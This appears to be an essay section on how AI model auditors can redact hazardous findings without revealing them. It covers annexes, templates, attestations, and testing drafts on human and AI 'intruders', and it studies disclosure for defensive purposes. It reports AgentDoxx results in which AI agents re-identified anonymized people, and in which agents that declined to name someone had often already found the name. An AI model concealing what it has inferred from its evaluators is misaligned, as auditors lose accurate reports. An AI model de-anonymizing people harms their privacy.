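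Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a public log of everything that researchers withhold as hazardous. A committee, normally including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside subject expert, would decide on each restriction. It would set out who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, and whether a partial release would be safe enough. The log would show the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision, and the names of the committee members who signed it. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and at least half of the committee reviewing the challenge would have to be new members.

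Navaie argues that such a short entry makes a restriction auditable without defeating it. That may be too optimistic, because even a short entry can hint at the hazard. If the outside expert is a virologist, the hazard is probably biological. A review date three months away may mean the committee is waiting for someone to fix a vulnerability, while a date five years away suggests a more lasting danger. A single standing committee would remove most of these clues if experts from several fields signed every entry and the interval between reviews was fixed. Navaie already calls for standing members when a claim would be used to justify deploying a model.

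The proposal would also require a lot of outside help, which researchers rarely use now. In a pilot check of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside group's attempt to refute the paper's central claim. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but it suggests that few projects have a suitable reviewer available.

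### One document at a time

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to check what several documents reveal together. STREAM assesses each report on its own, so a developer gets no credit for information published elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues chose this rule so that readers would have all the evidence in one place and nothing would "slip through the cracks". The rule discourages developers from moving evidence into a separate supplement, as Anthropic did with its staff survey questions. It also makes dangerous combinations of details within a report easier to spot, but reviewers do not have to compare the report with earlier ones.

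SB 53 requires developers to describe the redactions in every published version of a document, but it does not require them to redact the same information from each version. A developer could use the mosaic argument to justify redacting a harmless fact without identifying, even to an official, the other facts that would make it hazardous in combination. The federal rules on classifying compilations are stricter, because officials must be able to explain what the items reveal together. California developers also have no explicit duty to check for the mosaic effect before they publish.

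Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to do this, because they would know what the company has withheld and could compare each new report with earlier ones. But Charnock and colleagues do not give them that task. Navaie's log would help a reviewer check a new document against past restrictions, but because it is public, an adversary could use it the same way.

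## How can an auditor withhold a hazardous detail and reveal the least?

An auditor can prevent many leaks by deciding what a report will look like before seeing the test results. An invented case illustrates this.

Suppose an auditor tests every new model in four domains (biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and cybersecurity) and writes a chapter on each. One model in five produces a finding too hazardous to publish. No model produces more than one, and the finding is equally likely to be in any domain. A reader who knows this should start with a 20% chance that a new report has such a finding, or 5% for each domain. This report has one in cybersecurity.

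### Where to put the missing passage

If the auditor blacks out text only to hide hazardous findings, a black bar in the cybersecurity chapter raises the reader's estimate that the chapter has such a finding from 5% to 100%. The reader gains about 4.3 bits of information, about 2.3 from learning that a finding exists and two from learning which of the four domains it is in. An honest reader loses only the hidden passage and learns which chapter to treat with caution, but an adversary also learns where to start.

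The auditor could instead move the passage to a confidential annex and say at the front of the report that the annex exists. Readers still learn that there is a finding, but each of the four domains has a 25% chance of being its subject, so the two bits of information about the domain stay hidden. However, honest readers can't tell which chapter to doubt. The annex also won't hide the domain if the rest of the report reveals it, for example because the cybersecurity chapter is much shorter than usual or the acknowledgments include an extra security expert.

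If the auditor attaches an annex to every report, with or without a finding, readers learn nothing from its existence, and the chances stay at 20% and 5%. The annex can always hold the test questions and the model's answers, so it doesn't have to be a sham. But honest readers lose more, since they can't tell whether the model did anything alarming. The protection also works only if the auditor never makes an exception. If the auditor skips the annex for one harmless model to save time, readers learn that this model is clean and will wonder about the others.

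Government auditors already split reports in this way. *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's standards, allows a public report alongside a "limited use" report for the people responsible for acting on the recommendations. It warns auditors to consider whether public records laws could expose the restricted version, and says they may sometimes give the details orally instead. An AI auditor should also consider what the distribution list reveals. If the annex goes to the developer's biologists one month and its security engineers the next, anyone who sees the list can guess the hazard's domain.

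### Five other designs

The auditor could describe the finding more generally, such as "In one of the four domains, the model completed a hazardous task that earlier models could not." Each domain again has a 25% chance of being the one involved, but honest readers learn more than they would from a bare annex. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* calls this approach generalisation and describes measuring it with *k*-anonymity, which means that each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. In an audit report, a description should fit at least *k* findings that a knowledgeable reader would consider plausible.

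General wording can still be too specific. In *AgentDoxx*, AI agents with web search tried to name the real people behind invented interviews. On 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved, they were right 75.1% of the time on average. Masking names and similar details reduced this to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text reduced it to 45.9%. Ordinary details could identify people in combination, such as a job description, a project and a period of time. An auditor who changes a tool's name to "a common tool" but leaves the task's length, date and score may not have hidden much. Better rewriting can preserve more useful information for honest readers. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) report that their method kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful context than an earlier one, at comparable privacy.

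Another option is to give every redaction the same broad label, such as "withheld for safety, security or commercial reasons". Suppose half of the chapters without a hazardous finding have a redaction for commercial reasons, and this report has redactions in cybersecurity and biology. A reader should give each of those two domains a 10% chance of having a hazardous finding, and the others none. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census in England and Wales, does something similar. When its online table builder rejects a request, it doesn't show which rule the request broke, though it does suggest asking for less detail. In an audit report, a shared label also prevents honest readers from telling a safety gap from a trade secret. It protects little if the auditor has few commercial secrets to withhold, which gives the auditor an incentive to find more.

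The auditor could also publish results in bands. Each chapter might give the model a lower or upper rating, with the upper rating going to every domain with a hazardous finding and a quarter of the others. If only cybersecurity gets the upper rating, the chance that it has a hazardous finding rises from 5% to 20%. Honest readers lose the exact scores but still see where the model is relatively strong, which an adversary also wants to know. If the upper band covered nearly every domain, it would protect the finding, but the rating would be useless.

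With a fixed template, every chapter has the same fields, including a line saying that the auditor holds further details in confidence. Because the line always appears, it gives readers no reason to raise their 5% estimate for cybersecurity. A template also makes models easier to compare than an annex does, but it leaves little room for unexpected findings, which are often what safety researchers most want to read about. What the auditor enters in the fields can still reveal a finding. If the report lists 80 hours of testing for each of three domains and 300 for cybersecurity, the testers probably found something worth following up.

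Finally, the auditor could remove the passage without marking the gap and have an outside reviewer read everything. The reviewer would sign the same statement in every report, saying that the public conclusions are fair in light of anything the auditor left out. A reader who knows about this practice keeps their estimate at 5%, but one who assumes the chapter is complete will wrongly conclude that there was no hazardous finding.

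| What the auditor does | Chance of a finding in any domain | Chance of one in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 20% | 5% |
| Marks the cut in the chapter | 100% | 100% |
| Adds an annex only when there is a finding | 100% | 25% |
| Adds an annex to every report | 20% | 5% |
| Describes the finding in general terms | 100% | 25% |
| Uses one broad label, with bars in two chapters | 20% | 10% |
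| Uses bands, with only cybersecurity in the upper one | 20% | 20% |
| Uses a fixed template | 20% | 5% |
| Cuts silently, with a standard attestation | 20% | 5% |

The designs that leave an adversary at 5% also keep the public from learning that the finding exists. If the finding should change people's view of whether the model is safe, that hides too much, and the auditor can instead name the domain and apply the same designs to the tasks within it. For example, if the cybersecurity chapter covers four tasks, a template with identical fields for each can hide which task was hazardous.

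### Checking a draft against what is already public

Other people's statements can weaken any of these designs. Suppose the developer announces that the model's biology and chemistry results were clean. If the auditor adds an annex only when there is a finding, a reader who sees an annex will raise the chance of a cybersecurity finding from 25% to 50%. If every report has an annex, the chance rises only from 5% to 5.6%. A central register of what is withheld and what is already public helps the auditor catch this. The auditor can use it to estimate how far each new sentence, combined with everything in the register, would shift a reader's odds.

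The amount of detail an auditor can safely release can change over time. The ICO tells organizations to reassess a release when new data or new methods of attack appear. In its example, a public authority answers a researcher's yearly requests for statistics about the participants in a program, but refuses in the fourth year because fewer people are taking part, a high-profile event has made others more likely to try to identify them, and more information about them is public. The refusal protects the participants, but the researcher can infer from it that something has changed. An AI auditor could reduce this problem by starting with a level of detail it expects it can maintain.

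The auditor also has to apply the same rule to every version. The ONS did this for its 2021 census with software that gave each person's record a permanent random number. For each count in a table, the software added up the numbers of the people counted and used that total and the count to look up how much noise to add, so the same group of people got the same noise in every table. With fresh noise each time, someone could request the same count 100 times and average most of the noise away. An auditor can likewise choose one public description of a withheld finding and repeat it word for word in every report, interview and presentation, because each new paraphrase is another clue.

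### Testing a report on people

Before publishing, the auditor can ask people to work out what is missing. British statisticians began testing their data this way partly because of a court ruling. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance requested abortion statistics from the Department of Health, which refused to release the counts below ten. The High Court ruled against the department in 2011. According to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), a key reason was that the department lacked practical evidence that anyone could identify individuals. American courts, by contrast, have often accepted mosaic claims without such evidence.

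After the ruling, the ICO recommended a "motivated intruder" test. The imagined intruder is reasonably competent, can search the internet and public records, and may question people who know more. The ICO now lists AI chatbots among the sources such an intruder could use.

The ONS tested the 2011 census before publication with 18 "friendly intruders", nearly all of them its own staff, because the unpublished data required security clearance. Each spent about three and a half hours trying to identify people in draft tables for an area they had chosen, using one laptop with the tables and another with internet access. Tudor and colleagues report that the intruders claimed more than 50 times to have recognized someone. Claims about the intruders' own households or families were right 61% of the time, and claims about neighbors 36%. Of the claims made with at least 80% confidence, 47% were correct.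 The only claim that linked information from the internet to someone in the tables was wrong.

The ONS concluded that its protection created enough uncertainty, and used the results to decide which tables to review more closely. But the test measured only what 18 people with laptops could do by hand in an afternoon. The 2010 US census used similar swapping, and a reconstruction attack like the one on that census might have succeeded where the testers failed.

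The intruders were also more confident than they should have been. In a later test on the 2021 census, their average confidence was 74%, although they knew that the ONS had altered the data. The ONS worries that people will lose trust if they believe they can find themselves in a table, even if they are wrong. Wrong guesses about an audit report could similarly start rumors, so an auditor should record how confident the testers are as well as how often they are right. British guidance (Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*) still suggests such tests when an agency links survey data to administrative records, a case in which the mosaic effect is a particular concern.

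The auditor in the four-domain case could write four versions of the report, each as if the finding were in a different domain, and ask five testers to read each version and guess its domain. If the report hides the domain well, about five of the 20 testers will guess correctly. Twelve or more would guess correctly by luck less than once in 1,000 such tests. Using four versions guards against a misleading result, because testers who have just read about AI hacking might choose cybersecurity regardless of the report's content. It also keeps the testers from learning which version is real.

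### Testing it on AI systems

AI agents can take the same test, but an auditor who uses only one cheap model could be badly misled. In *AgentDoxx*, after researchers masked the names in the 143 interviews, the weakest agent with web search identified 26.6% of the people and the strongest identified 85.3%. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) identified 15 to 28% of the people in the full set of 822 interviews without searching, so the auditor should test what models can work out from their training alone as well as what they can find online.

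A model may also work out the answer and decline to give it. When the researchers told the agents to protect people's privacy, average accuracy fell to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld a name, it had already found it in its search. A model might similarly refuse to identify a hazardous task it has inferred, and the auditor would mistake the refusal for evidence that the report is safe. To avoid this, the auditor has to read the agent's searches as well as its final answer.

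The strongest agents' confidence was a good indicator of which guesses were correct. Across six configurations with web search, 18 to 45% of all guesses were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of high-confidence guesses. The most confident census intruders did much worse, though they had a different task. Well-calibrated guesses are more dangerous because an adversary can act on the confident ones and waste little effort on mistakes.

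An auditor can also use records of successful attacks to decide what to cut. The researchers trained a small model on such records to find the most revealing passages. Removing the passages it chose, 2.64% of the text, reduced average accuracy to 35.1%. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well (34.2%), but several agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and still found the right person.

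Like other results on identifying people, these rates are only a rough guide to audit reports. But the auditor can use the same procedure of attacking the draft, rewriting it and attacking it again.

### Silence or a mark?

The best argument for removing a detail without marking the cut is that a mark helps adversaries immediately, while it gives most honest readers only a reason to ask questions that the auditor won't answer. Marks also reduce trust somewhat, as Nyhan and colleagues found using black boxes that hid nothing.

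But a silent cut can do more damage if readers discover it. If an auditor makes a silent cut in each of ten reports, and each cut has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 40%. Readers would then have reason to doubt all ten reports, and many others that were complete. They would also have in mind bad precedents such as the one McCaslin and colleagues cite: the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An auditor may have much better motives, but outsiders can't see them. An auditor who is free to cut silently could also do it to protect a client from embarrassment.

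GAO's standards mostly favor disclosure. Auditors who exclude sensitive information should say that they omitted something and why, though they may do so in general terms. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal illegal practices. But they don't need to mention an omission if the missing information isn't necessary to the audit's objectives. If the objective is to establish whether a model is dangerous, the existence of a serious cybersecurity finding is necessary information, but the name of the tool that testers used usually isn't.

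A standing notice could remove much of the conflict. Every report would state that the auditor may have removed certain kinds of hazardous detail without marking where. Readers would have no reason to assume that a report was complete, and an adversary would learn nothing about a particular model from the notice. But the notice alone would let the auditor hide almost anything, so it needs an outside attestation.

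The attestation can do this only if the reviewer sees all the evidence, including material that was never in the draft, and is free to refuse to sign. It must also have the same wording every time, whereas STREAM requires an attestation only when a developer has withheld something. If the reviewer refuses, the auditor should correct the report before publishing it, because a report without the usual signature would alarm readers. An honest reviewer could not sign a cybersecurity chapter that said the testers had found nothing serious when they had. Attestation therefore resolves the conflict fairly well when the withheld detail is a tool or a task, but not when it is a danger that would change the report's verdict. It also does little for readers who distrust the reviewer as much as the auditor.

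The auditor can strengthen trust later by reporting how often it made silent cuts. If it discloses after three years that it did so in six of 30 reports, readers can judge whether that seems excessive, but each report still has only a 20% chance of being one of the six. Navaie's proposal has a similar idea in its "disclosure ladder", whose four levels are full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders and delayed release. At the last level, researchers announce the restriction and the reason for it now, and release the material once the risk has fallen. However, a project that withholds material gets full marks for transparency only if it lists what it has withheld. In the four-domain case, that list would name the domain, so the auditor would have to restrict it to reviewers.

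### When defenders need the detail

People can learn from an attestation that a report's conclusions are sound, but they can't use it to protect themselves. Suppose the cybersecurity finding is that the model can break into a common type of server. If one company can fix the problem for everyone, the auditor can tell that company privately. If thousands of operators must each change a setting, the auditor can't reach them all without also informing adversaries. Publishing the details is then probably safer, provided that the operators can act on them quickly. The case for publishing is stronger if adversaries could find the same weakness with the same model.

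McCaslin and colleagues argue that published results give outsiders time to prepare safeguards and defensive technologies. They think this especially matters for open-weight models, because developers often can't reverse the release. But if the report describes how to draw out a dangerous ability, an adversary can use that method on a downloaded copy indefinitely. The auditor should therefore publish the weakness in the servers and how to fix it, but not how the testers got the model to exploit it.

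*AgentDoxx* published its methods and results because the models it tested were publicly available and easy to misuse. It kept the invented interviews and the names of the people behind them private. The researchers also tried to identify the people in a set of real interviews that Anthropic had released, and they told the company what they found without publishing any identities.

If the finding were in biology, withholding it would usually make more sense. Fewer organizations could act on the details, so the auditor could tell most of them privately, and no software update would remove the danger. But treating the domains differently creates another redaction signal. Suppose readers know that a report has a hazardous finding and that the auditor always publishes cybersecurity findings within a year. If a year passes without publication, they can rule out cybersecurity, and the chance for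 each of the other three domains rises from 25% to 33%. The auditor could avoid this by letting the software maker announce the fix without mentioning the audit, but then the public wouldn't learn that an AI model had found the weakness.
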